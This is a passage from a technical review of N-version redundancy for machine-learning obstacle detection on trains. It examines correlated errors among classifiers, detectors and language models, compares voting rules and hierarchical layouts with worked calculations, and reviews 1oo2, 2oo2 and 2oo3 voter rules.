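When p is one in a million and ρ is only 0.01, the first term is ten thousand times the second, and the favourable scenario needs about 37 billion frames. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that proving the correlation is low enough for the shortcut to work would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

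They then measured correlations between small neural networks, using pictures of handwritten letters in 26 classes from EMNIST and small photographs from CIFAR10, the collection that Koeda and colleagues used. For each pair of networks, they varied whether the two learned from the same half of the training data or from separate halves, whether one had an extra layer, and whether both drew their random starting weights in the same way. They tried each of the eight combinations ten times.

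| What differed within the pair | EMNIST correlation | EMNIST accuracy | CIFAR10 correlation | CIFAR10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the list | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Architecture and initialiser | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture and the initialiser had almost no effect on the correlation between errors. Using separate training data lowered it, but even the most diverse pairs stayed near 0.60, and statistical tests rejected independence for every combination.

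Training on separate data did not reduce joint errors, because accuracy fell along with correlation. If the two networks in a pair were about equally accurate, the correlation formula gives the share of pictures that both got wrong. On EMNIST, this share was about 6.5 percent for both the least and the most diverse pairs. Independent networks as accurate as the most diverse pairs would both have been wrong on only 1.1 percent of the letters. On CIFAR10, the share rose from about 22 percent for the least diverse pairs to about 26 percent for the most diverse. Gottschalk and colleagues state that all the networks trained on half the data, which leaves the loss of accuracy unexplained.

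*Hidden Clones* offers another way to read such a correlation. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which concerns groups of models that process both pictures and text, uses a formula for the effective number of independent votes among n equally correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.58, the train's nine classifiers would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes, and adding more classifiers could not raise this above about 1.7. The formula describes the spread of the vote total, so it is only a rough guide to how often the majority is wrong.

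#### Confidence and shared errors

Gottschalk and colleagues also tested whether the correlation disappeared among pictures of similar difficulty. They used entropy as a stand-in for difficulty, since entropy is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one label and high when it spreads the probability over many. They sorted the pictures into eight equal groups by the combined entropy of the two networks.

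For the most diverse EMNIST pairs, the correlation was 1.0 in the two most confident groups and 0.27 in the least confident one. On CIFAR10 it fell from 0.99 to 0.23. So when both networks were very confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Neither a confidence threshold nor a vote would catch such errors. Entropy measures the networks' uncertainty about a picture, which can differ from how hard the picture is to classify.

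The low correlation in the least confident group is not very reassuring either, because errors are frequent there. If two networks were each wrong on 40 percent of such pictures and their errors had a correlation of 0.27, both would still be wrong on about 22 percent.

#### Training networks to make different mistakes

The researchers next tried to make the networks' errors less correlated by penalising each network during training for giving probability to the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation on EMNIST to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5 to almost 94.5 percent. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but mainly by making the individual networks worse, as their average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent.

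With five networks, the shortfall from independence was easier to see. The ordinary networks, each trained separately, were 91 percent accurate. If their errors were independent, at least three of the five would be right on more than 99 percent of the letters. In the experiment, at least three were right on 92 percent, so four extra networks added about one percentage point. (The theoretical value printed in the paper is 96 percent, but its formula gives over 99 percent for the accuracy it states.)

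#### Different views of the same object

The last experiment used the 3D-MNIST data set, which represents handwritten digits as clouds of points in space. To give each network a different view, the researchers rotated the clouds by five fixed angles, flattened each result into a picture and trained one network per angle. The average correlation between these networks was 0.24, far lower than in the other experiments.

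The individual networks were weaker, with accuracies between 70 and 82 percent, but voting helped them more. At least three of the five were right on 82 percent of the digits, against an average of 75 percent for one network. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on 90 percent. Penalizing shared errors brought no further benefit.

This is the study's best result for redundancy, but it does not show how a camera, a lidar and a radar would behave together. All five views of a digit came from the same cloud of points, so no view had better information about distance, and darkness or rain could not affect one view without affecting the others. Real sensors differ in these ways, so their errors may well be less correlated. But those errors may also have shared causes that were absent from the digit experiment, such as heavy snow or a wrong estimate of where the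 track runs. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly to physically different sensors. The study also used small networks and tiny pictures, which is another reason to be cautious about applying its numbers to a train.

### Counting objects instead of pictures

A train's camera often records several objects at once, so marking a whole picture "right" or "wrong" is too coarse. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. Suppose a picture shows three people near the track. Both versions find the first person, only one finds the second, and neither finds the third. Since neither version is entirely right, coverage and certainty for this picture are both zero, even though the versions together found two of the three people.

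In October 2026, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, proposed measures that count objects. For each picture, let O be all the real objects plus any false boxes that the versions drew. An error is a missed object or a false box. Then

object-level coverage = 1 − average of (errors common to every version / |O|),

object-level certainty = 1 − average of (errors made by at least one version / |O|).

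The average runs over all the pictures. In the example with three people, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

Nagao and Machida collected their test pictures in CARLA, a driving simulator that provides the true position of every object. They mounted five cameras on the front of a simulated car, 30 centimetres apart, and took 2,000 pictures with each. One set of systems ran the same detector, YOLOv8n, on progressively more cameras, while the other ran progressively more detectors, all different, on the centre camera.

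| Versions | Coverage, adding cameras | Certainty, adding cameras | Coverage, adding detectors | Certainty, adding detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Adding a second detector increased coverage as much as adding four cameras. The cameras were of one type and placed close together, so they photographed nearly the same scene, and the result is not evidence against adding a lidar.

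#### Pairs and triples of detectors

The researchers then tested every pair and every triple from a pool of seven detectors. FCOS and SSD, which differ in design, had the highest coverage of any pair, at 0.929. The best triple added RT-DETR to this pair and reached 0.947. Three detectors from the YOLO family reached only 0.869, less than many pairs of unrelated detectors.

Better coverage did not improve the output by a similar amount. Nagao and Machida scored the combined detections by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false boxes. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. Under a majority rule, the triple with the highest coverage scored 0.557, and no triple scored above 0.571. When the system accepted every box that any version drew, the best triple scored 0.593, slightly above RetinaNet alone. A system of four detectors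 scored 0.609 when it accepted boxes on which at least two agreed.

Part of the reason is that the measure also counts false boxes as errors that the other version can cover. If a picture contains one tree and both versions miss it, coverage is zero. If one version also draws four false boxes in empty places and the other correctly draws nothing there, the measure counts those four errors as covered. Coverage then rises to 4/5, even though neither version has found the tree. For a train, a developer should therefore calculate coverage for missed obstacles alone.

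Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third detector that has low certainty with both of the existing ones. Their example is RT-DETR, which gave the best result when added to FCOS and SSD. But in their table, YOLOv5n had lower certainty with FCOS and with SSD than YOLOv11n did, but adding it gave lower coverage, 0.937 against 0.941. Low certainty can mean that a detector makes different errors or that it makes many errors. A developer can measure the coverage of each candidate triple directly, which takes little extra work once all the detectors have processed the test pictures.

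#### Do the two measures limit every voting rule?

Nagao and Machida claim that, for any voting strategy,

object-level certainty ≤ reliability ≤ object-level coverage.

They argue that voting can neither correct an error that every version makes nor discard a correct detection on which every version agrees. The three rules they tested accept a box if any version, at least half of the versions, or all of them drew it. Both claims are true of these three rules, but not of every voting rule.

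Many practical systems discard boxes with low confidence, so the voter can reject a detection that is unanimous and correct. For example, all three versions might detect a tree at dusk with an average confidence of 0.5 when the voter requires 0.6. If this happens often, it can lower the share of correct outputs.

Nagao and Machida define reliability as the probability that the system does not output errors, and they allow the system to discard doubtful outputs. Under this definition, certainty and coverage cannot both be limits on reliability, whether or not a discarded output counts as an error. If it doesn't count, a rule that discards everything has a reliability of 1, which is above coverage. If it does, the same rule has a reliability of 0, which is below certainty. The distinction matters on a train, which can brake when the system signals that it is abstaining but will miss a tree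 if the system silently discards the box around it.

The upper limit also fails for rules that average boxes. Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10. Versions A and B both draw a box of the right size 3 units too far right, but A's is also 1 unit too high and B's is 1 unit too low. In this study, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. For both A and B the ratio is 63/137, or 0.46, so both are wrong. The average of their boxes is still 3 units too far right but at the correct height, which raises the ratio to 70/130, or 0.54, and makes it correct. Nagao and Machida did not test weighted boxes fusion, which averages boxes in this way, and they list this omission among the limitations of their study.

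The limits do hold under narrower conditions, where the rule keeps every detection that all versions agree on and outputs only boxes that at least one version drew. A plain majority vote among labels meets the corresponding conditions.

### How often language models share a wrong answer

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. These models are very different from obstacle detectors, but many different companies have built them, so they are a good test of whether separately developed systems make different mistakes. Multiple-choice tests also show whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer.

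Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers from two public rankings of models. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The other ranking covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

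Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 7 percentage points in the larger group of models and 2 in the smaller. A shared base architecture added about 8 points in the larger group. Using models from different companies did not guarantee different errors, however. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

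More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. This is a problem for a designer who wants to combine the best models available. Some of the similarity may come from the tests themselves, because strong models answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors fall on hard, ambiguous or mislabelled ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six cases in which four models agreed on an answer that was graded as wrong. In two, the answer was correct and only its format differed. The other four were real shared errors, including one in which all four models gave a reaction's energy per mole instead of per gram.

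#### Correcting for tempting wrong answers

Some wrong options attract almost everyone, so a baseline of random choice understates how often even unrelated models would give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten sets of questions. They divided the number of cases in which two models gave the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one was wrong. This gives lower numbers than the measure Kim and colleagues used, which divides by only the cases in which both were wrong. If at least one model is wrong on 100 questions, both are wrong on 40 of them, and they give the same wrong answer on 24, Tieman and Markou's measure gives 24 percent and Kim's gives 60 percent.

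Tieman and Markou then estimated the agreement to expect from the two models' error rates and from how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models. The corrected score is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected. The study compared this score with the differences between the models' writing on 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts. One measure of difference compared the meaning of the answers. The other used a file-compression program, which can shorten two texts more effectively together if they share patterns.

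Differences in meaning did not predict shared errors. The average κ was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. Differences in patterns were a better predictor, with κ falling from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, though even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected. The method could help a developer shortlist models before testing, but the association was modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and meaning.

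*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a more detailed measure, CAPA, which also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Two models may choose different options while giving nearly the same probabilities to all of them, or choose the same option with very different confidence. CAPA needs these probabilities, which a supplier may not provide.

#### What the shared errors do to a vote

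In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen language models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The paper does not describe this as a pairwise rate, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found.

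All fifteen models were right on 31.1 percent of the questions (the certainty), and at least one was right on 98.4 percent (the coverage). A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap between the vote and the coverage to correlated errors, and conclude that the models collectively have the answer but that no unsupervised voting rule can recover it.

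The coverage figure is weak evidence for such collective knowledge. If fifteen models picked at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 98.7 percent of questions. Coverage rises as models are added, even if the new ones pick at random, so it is a poor basis for comparing groups of different sizes. Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the questions. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models did not receive, and one contained contradictory numbers.

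Models have shown strong correlations on other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models forecasting on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.52 between the outputs of five models, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. That estimate may include agreement on right answers and so overstate how often the models err together.

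*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favorable result, with errors in committees of different models weakly correlated enough for majority voting to work in practice. This is compatible with the other measurements, because voting can help even when errors are correlated. In the Colombian test, the vote beat eleven of the fifteen models and was almost ten percentage points better than their average. But the best model alone made about 40 percent fewer errors than the vote on those questions.

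## Combining several classifiers inside each unit

A majority vote counts a weak classifier's answer as much as a strong one's, which helps explain how a vote among fifteen language models could do worse than the best single model on Colombian law. Each unit on the train could instead combine its classifiers' answers using their scores or past accuracy.

### Six rules and one disagreement

Suppose a tree lies across the rails at dusk and one unit's classifiers respond as follows. Past accuracy is the share of earlier test pictures each classifier labelled correctly.

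| Classifier | Score for "clear" | Score for "blocked" | Answer | Past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | clear | 80% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | clear | 80% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | blocked | 98% |

Six common rules turn these answers into three different outcomes.

| Rule | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Count the answers. Output the label with more than half of them, or nothing if no label has more than half. | clear, 2 to 1 |
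| Plurality | Count the answers. Output the label with the most, even if that is less than half. | clear, 2 to 1 |
| Averaged scores | Average each label's scores over the classifiers. Output the label with the highest average. | blocked, 0.62 to 0.38 |
| Votes weighted by past accuracy | For each label, add the past accuracies of the classifiers that chose it. Output the label with the highest sum. | clear, 1.60 to 0.98 |
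| Maximum likelihood | Calculate how probable the three answers would be if each label were true. Output the label that makes them most probable. | blocked, 75% to 25% |
| Abstention below a threshold | Apply one of the rules above. Output its label only if the winning value reaches a set level, here 90% under maximum likelihood. | no label |

Majority and plurality always agree when three classifiers choose between two labels. If five classifiers answer "tree", "tree", "person", "cow" and "clear", no label has a majority, but "tree" has a plurality. If three classifiers give three different answers, the vote is tied even under plurality. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives this deadlock as a reason to try weighted votes. A train can avoid some deadlocks by merging labels before the vote, since "tree" and "person" both mean that the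 track is blocked.

With three classifiers and two labels, weighting each vote by the classifier's past accuracy always gives the same result as a majority vote if all three are right more than half the time. Any two weights then add up to more than 1, so they outweigh the third, which cannot exceed 1.

Maximum-likelihood voting gives a very accurate classifier more influence. If the track is blocked, classifiers 1 and 2 are wrong and classifier 3 is right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.0392. If it is clear, the probability of the same answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0128. Dividing 0.0392 by the sum of the two gives 75 percent for "blocked". For r possible labels, the formula in Kim, Vouk and McAllister's *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* is

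L(j) = product of pᵢ for versions that chose j × product of (1 − pᵢ)/(r − 1) for the others,

where pᵢ is the past accuracy of version i. If all versions are equally accurate, and more accurate than a random choice among the labels, this rule gives the same result as plurality. The extra work pays off only when the versions differ in accuracy.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If classifiers 1 and 2 always made the same mistakes, their two answers would count as one, and the probability of "blocked" would rise from 75 to 92 percent. That exceeds the 90 percent threshold, so ignoring the correlation would make the unit abstain when it should report the tree.

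The calculation also assumes that every label is equally probable before the classifiers answer. If only one picture in a thousand shows a blocked track, the same three answers imply a probability of about 0.3 percent that the track is blocked. Even that chance of hitting a tree may justify braking, so a designer who includes the true frequency of obstacles should set a much lower threshold for "blocked" than for "clear".

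### Why averaging needs comparable scores

Averaging uses each classifier's confidence, which a vote discards. In the example, classifiers 1 and 2 score "clear" only slightly above "blocked", while classifier 3 scores "blocked" far above "clear". With more than two labels, averaging can choose a label that no classifier ranked first, if all of them ranked it a close second.

Averaging works only if a score means the same thing from each classifier. Otherwise, one overconfident classifier can outweigh the other two. Suppose classifier 1 were overconfident and gave "clear" 0.99 instead of 0.55. Its answer and accuracy would be unchanged, but the average for "clear" would rise from 0.38 to 0.53, and the unit would miss the tree.

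Combining different kinds of model makes this problem worse. A random forest's score may be the share of its trees that chose a label, while a support vector classifier produces a distance from a boundary, which isn't a probability. Developers therefore calibrate the scores on pictures they didn't use for training. After calibration, a classifier should be right on about 90 percent of the pictures it scores at 0.9. A common method for neural networks divides the raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which changes the confidence but not the answer.

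Calibration on summer pictures may not hold in snow, however. Averaging also can't correct the confident shared errors that Gottschalk and colleagues found.

### One vote of nine or two rounds of three

The final voter could also skip the per-unit aggregation and count all nine answers itself. This flat vote would use the same computers and classifiers as the two-level vote. To compare the two, suppose there are two labels and each classifier is wrong on 10 percent of pictures, independently of the others. Real errors are more correlated, so results calculated this way are useful for comparing layouts but much too optimistic as predictions.

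The flat vote is wrong if at least five of the nine classifiers are wrong. The binomial formula for a majority of equally able, independent voters, which Shapley and Grofman set out in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, gives

flat error = sum of C(9, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁻ʲ for j from 5 to 9,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j classifiers from nine. The first term is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00083, and the total is 0.00089, or 0.089 percent.

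For the two-level vote, the same calculation applies twice. A unit is wrong if two or three of its classifiers are:

u = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The output is wrong if two or three units are:

3u²(1 − u) + u³ = 0.0023, or 0.23 percent.

The two-level vote therefore makes about 2.6 times as many errors. The layouts differ only in the two cases from the first nine-classifier example, where the two-level vote can be wrong with only four wrong classifiers and can be right with five. Each case can happen in 27 ways, but any particular set of four wrong classifiers is nine times as likely as any particular set of five, so the two-level vote adds more errors than it avoids.

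Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, prove that a flat vote is more accurate than a hierarchical vote with any number of levels whenever the voters are independent, equally accurate and right more than half the time. A two-level vote does worst when the number of groups equals the number of members in each group, as with three units of three classifiers. They show this for large numbers of voters and found the same pattern in calculations for smaller numbers.

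#### When one unit fails

The order reverses if one unit fails and always votes wrongly. In the flat vote, its three wrong answers need only two more among the other six classifiers:

1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.114, or 11.4 percent.

In the two-level vote, the output is wrong if either of the other units is wrong:

1 − 0.972² = 0.055, or 5.5 percent.

The broken unit has a third of the votes in both layouts, and two more errors can make the result wrong. In the flat vote, these can come from any two of the six working classifiers, which gives 15 possible pairs. The two-level vote fails only if both errors are in the same unit, which leaves 6 pairs.

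| Condition | Flat vote | Two-level vote |
|---|---|---|
| All units work | 0.089% | 0.23% |
| One unit always votes wrongly | 11.4% | 5.5% |

Let q be the chance that one unit is down in this way, and ignore the much smaller chance that two are. The layouts are equally good when

(1 − q) × 0.00089 + q × 0.1143 = (1 − q) × 0.00231 + q × 0.0552,

which gives a q of about 2.3 percent. Hardware faults alone are unlikely to reach that level. In the earlier example, each unit had a failure probability of 0.0001, so the chance that one of the three was down was only 0.03 percent. Mud on a camera that serves only one unit could have the same effect as a broken computer, though, and would be much more common.

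The reversal point also depends strongly on the classifiers' accuracy, and is roughly 3e² for a small error rate e. If each classifier is wrong on 1 percent of pictures instead of 10, the point falls to about 0.03 percent, the same as the chance of a hardware failure in the example. Better classifiers thus strengthen the case for two levels, because independent errors become rare and a failed unit becomes the main danger.

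#### Groups that differ in accuracy

Böttcher and Kernell give an example in which two-level voting is more accurate than flat voting even without a complete failure. Two groups have three active voters each and a third has five, and members of the large group are wrong as often as the others are right. If that rate is 90 percent, the formulas give about 95 percent correct outcomes for the two-level vote and 68 percent for the flat vote. On a train, a unit with five classifiers behind a dirty lens would have five votes in a flat count but only one in a two-level count.

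*Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (Kao and Couzin, 2019) reports another exception, found in simulations of animal groups. Each animal followed either its own information or a cue that was the same for all. With independent information, accuracy was lowest when the number of subgroups was about equal to the number of animals in each. With a shared cue, the same arrangement often gave the highest accuracy. Voting in subgroups makes a large group behave like a smaller one, in which the shared cue has less influence.

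The benefit for nine classifiers may be small. If each classifier is wrong on 60 percent of pictures taken in low sun, and their errors on those pictures are independent, the flat vote is wrong on 73.3 percent of them and the two-level vote on 71.6 percent, so neither output would be safe to use.

### Where to put similar models

Kao and Couzin leave open whether members with correlated information should be in the same subgroup or different ones. The train's designers face the same choice. Suppose the nine classifiers come from three model families, each with three members that share a design or training data. The designers can give each family its own unit or put one member of each family on each unit.

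Suppose that all three classifiers in one family misclassify a picture, and the other six err independently 10 percent of the time. If the family has its own unit, that unit is wrong, and the output is wrong if either of the other two units is also wrong. The calculation is the same as for a failed unit, so the error rate is 5.5 percent.

If the family is spread out, every unit starts with one wrong answer. A unit is then wrong if at least one of its other two classifiers is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Two or three wrong units give a wrong output:

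3 × 0.19² × 0.81 + 0.19³ = 0.095, or 9.5 percent.

Grouping is therefore better as long as the hardware works. Now suppose that a unit also fails and votes wrongly, and that this unit does not contain the family in the grouped layout. With grouping, two of the three units are then wrong, so the output is always wrong. With spreading, the output is right only if both working units are right, so it is wrong in 34 percent of cases (1 − 0.81²).

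| Condition | Family on one unit | Family spread over units | Flat vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family errs | 5.5% | 9.5% | 11.4% |
| One family errs and a different unit fails | 100% | 34% | 100% |

In the second case, the flat vote fails wherever the family members are placed, because at least five classifiers are wrong. If two whole families misclassify the same picture, all three arrangements fail.

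The failed unit may be the one that holds the family, in which case grouping loses nothing extra. If each unit is equally likely to fail, spreading is better only when the chance that a unit has failed at the moment the family errs is above about 10 percent. That would be very high for independent hardware faults. It is more plausible if the same event causes both problems, such as a snowstorm that confuses one model family and blocks one unit's camera.

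#### A cautious rule changes the answer

These figures all depend on a majority vote inside each unit. Suppose instead that each unit reports "blocked" if any of its three classifiers does, which is the rule in Gleirscher and colleagues' modules. Suppose also that one family of classifiers misses the tree.

If the family is spread across the units, a unit misses the tree only when both of its other classifiers miss it, which happens in 1 percent of cases. The final two-out-of-three vote then misses it in about 0.03 percent. If the whole family is on one unit, that unit always misses the tree and each of the others misses it in 0.1 percent of cases, so the final vote misses it in about 0.2 percent. Putting the family on one unit now makes a miss almost seven times as likely as spreading it, because spreading leaves every unit with two other classifiers that can detect the tree.

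The drawback is many false alarms. If each classifier also had a 10 percent chance of reporting an obstacle on an empty track, the final output would be a false alarm 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.23 percent under majority voting at both levels. Designers therefore have to choose the placement and the per-unit rule together.

### Experiments with one level of voting

No published experiment appears to have tested the full layout, with several different classifiers on each of several computers and a vote at both levels. The experiments below concern the first level, where one rule combines several models or programs.

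#### Weights based on past results

In the late 1990s, Kim, Vouk and McAllister tested maximum-likelihood voting on 20 versions of an aviation program written by separate teams. The versions' failure rates ranged from below 1 percent to more than 60 percent, and many of their failures were strongly correlated. The researchers estimated each version's accuracy on 500 test cases, then used another 500 to compare voting rules in groups of three, five and seven versions.

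Maximum-likelihood voting was usually at least as good as the best version in a group, while majority and plurality voting usually were not. Its advantage was largest when the versions differed greatly in accuracy. In one exception, a group of five, the best version was right on all 500 cases, plurality voting on 494, majority voting on 486 and maximum-likelihood voting on 481. Weaker versions that gave the same wrong answer could outweigh the perfect one, because the formula treated their agreement as independent evidence. Kim, Vouk and McAllister conclude that such exceptions raise safety concerns for life-critical uses. They did not test the variant that issues a warning when the likelihood is below a threshold.

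A classifier's past accuracy can reflect hardware errors. Zhang and Shanbhag (2016), in *Error-Resilient Machine Learning in Near Threshold Voltage via Classifier Ensemble*, simulated chips that run at very low voltage to save energy. At such voltages, some signals arrive too late and the chip stores a wrong value (a timing error). They compared how well a support vector machine and a vote among ten decision trees classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. They simulated 30 chips of each design, with different random delays.

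Their improved voter gives each tree the weight

p = a(1 − t) + (1 − a)t,

where a is the tree's accuracy without timing errors and t is the chance that a timing error flips its answer. The second term is there because a flip turns a wrong answer into a right one. A tree with an accuracy of 95 percent and a 40 percent chance of a flip has a weight of only 0.59.

Under large delay variations, accuracy varied between chips by 16.8 percent for the support vector machine, 3.2 percent for a majority vote of trees and 1.4 percent for the trees with the new weights. A single tree varied about as much as the support vector machine, so most of the improvement came from the vote rather than the simpler circuits. The effect of the weights is harder to isolate, because Zhang and Shanbhag also gave the reweighted trees different numerical precisions to make their timing errors less alike. As explained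 earlier, weights of this kind would rarely change a majority vote among only three classifiers.

#### Labels or scores from similar networks

Proenza, González and Arguimbau (2019), in *First exploration of the potential of diverse training and voting*, compared majority voting with summing the classifiers' scores, which gives the same label as averaging them. They trained a small neural network several times on handwritten digits, using all 60,000 training images for some versions and a random third or fifth for others. The table shows accuracy on 10,000 test images, averaged over ten repetitions, for networks trained in batches of 100.

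| Versions | Images per version | One network | Majority vote | Summed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60,000 | 99.23% | 99.30% | 99.32% |
| 5 | 60,000 | 99.22% | 99.32% | 99.33% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 98.72% | 98.94% | 99.01% |
| 5 | 12,000 | 98.52% | 98.76% | 98.83% |

Summing scores was slightly better than voting on labels in every row. The networks shared one design and one training method, which probably made their scores fairly comparable. Going from three to five fully trained versions added about one correct image in 10,000. Voting did not make up for smaller training sets, since one network trained on all the images beat every vote among networks trained on only some of them.

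Voting helps on average, but it may not help a particular system. Among the fully trained networks in the first row, the best single network reached 99.36 percent, while the worst vote reached 99.26 percent. Proenza and colleagues suggest running each version on a different computer to tolerate hardware faults as well, but they did not test this.

#### Trained combiners and the cost of more models

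A developer can train another model to combine the classifiers' answers instead of using a fixed rule. *The More the Merrier* (Omar, Bogner and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with majority voting in groups of two to four models. The study used four simple kinds of model, including decision trees and support vector machines, on four tabular datasets. Majority voting was more accurate and used less energy than the trained combiner. Larger groups used significantly more energy but were not significantly more accurate.

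Omar and colleagues recommend groups of two or at most three models, but they broke ties in favour of the more accurate model. Two models tie whenever they disagree, so the output is always that of the more accurate one. A second model is useful for safety only if the system abstains or takes the more cautious answer when the two disagree. The study also did not include deep neural networks, so its accuracy results may not apply to a train's camera.

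A unit can save some time by not waiting for every classifier. In *SQUAD* (2026), neural networks vote in order, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and the count stops once one label has a majority that the remaining votes cannot overturn. The system accepts the label only if it passes a statistical test. Otherwise, the networks continue to a later stage. On the train, two fast classifiers that agree could settle a unit's decision before the third finishes. Engineers would still want to record the third answer, because a growing number of disagreements may be an early sign of a fault.

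#### Cooperating models that can reject a picture

In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), Aldomà, Brando and colleagues tested a chain of models instead of a vote. A separate network first estimates whether model 1 will label the picture correctly. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system uses model 1's label. Otherwise the picture goes to a second pair of networks and then, if needed, to a third. If no estimate is high enough, the system rejects the picture and leaves the decision to an outside safety measure.

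They tried this on 12,630 pictures of German road signs in 43 classes.

| System | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Chain of three models with rejection | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

The chain removed almost four-fifths of the wrong answers and gave slightly more right ones. Of the answers it gave, 11 percent were still wrong. A train that rejected 28 percent of its pictures would also stop constantly, unless other units or later pictures could supply the missing answers.

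Rejection contributed more than the specialised models did. Of the 3,533 rejected pictures, model 3 would have labelled 412 correctly, but model 1 would have labelled 937 correctly. Aldomà and colleagues compared the chain only with a model that had to answer every time, so it is unclear how much better the chain is than one model with a simple confidence threshold. The chain also uses only one model's answer for each picture, so a confident error by that model becomes the output, whereas in a vote the other models could outvote it.

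## How the final voter decides, and how it can fail

In the simplest design, the final voter receives only a one-word decision, "clear" or "blocked", from each of the three units, with no picture or confidence scores. The designer has to choose how many units must report "clear" before the train may proceed.

### How many units must report "clear"

Suppose each unit misses the obstacle in 1 percent of pictures of a blocked track and reports an obstacle in 2 percent of pictures of an empty one. Suppose also that the units err independently, as in the comparison of flat and two-level votes.

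| Rule for "clear" | Unsafe errors per 10,000 pictures of blocked track | Needless stops per 10,000 pictures of empty track | If one unit sends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit alone | 100 | 200 | The train stops |
| 1oo2 | 199 | 4 | The other unit decides alone |
| 2oo2 | 1 | 396 | The train stops |
| 2oo3 | 3 | 12 | The other two continue as 2oo2 |
| Unanimity of three (3oo3) | 0.01 | 588 | The train stops |

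The 1oo2 rule lets the train go if either unit reports "clear", so it misses almost twice as many obstacles as a single unit. The 2oo2 rule requires both units to report "clear", which removes nearly all the misses but adds together the two units' false alarms. At 25 pictures per second, 396 false alarms per 10,000 pictures is about one every second. A real train would so brake only if the alarm lasted for several pictures, and it would lose some braking distance while it waited.

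The 2oo3 rule makes three times as many unsafe errors as 2oo2, because any of three pairs of units can miss the obstacle together, but it causes only about a thirtieth of the needless stops. *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation* (Flammini, Marrone and colleagues, 2013) uses the same factor of three for railway control computers. In the layout it describes, an external device shuts down a unit that disagrees with the other two, and the remaining pair continues under 2oo2. On the example train, a unit can disagree without being faulty, so such a device could shut down the only unit whose classifiers recognise snow-covered trees.

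A rule's name depends on which output the votes are counted for. A 2oo2 rule for "clear" is a 1oo2 rule for "blocked", since one "blocked" vote is enough to stop the train. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns usually count the votes for shutting down, so they would call this rule 1oo2. If a specification asks for "1oo2" without naming the output, a supplier could build a 1oo2 rule for "clear", which is the most dangerous rule in the table.

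### Ties, late votes and no majority

Two units can tie, and so can three. If they answer "tree", "person" and "clear", no label has the two votes that 2oo3 requires.

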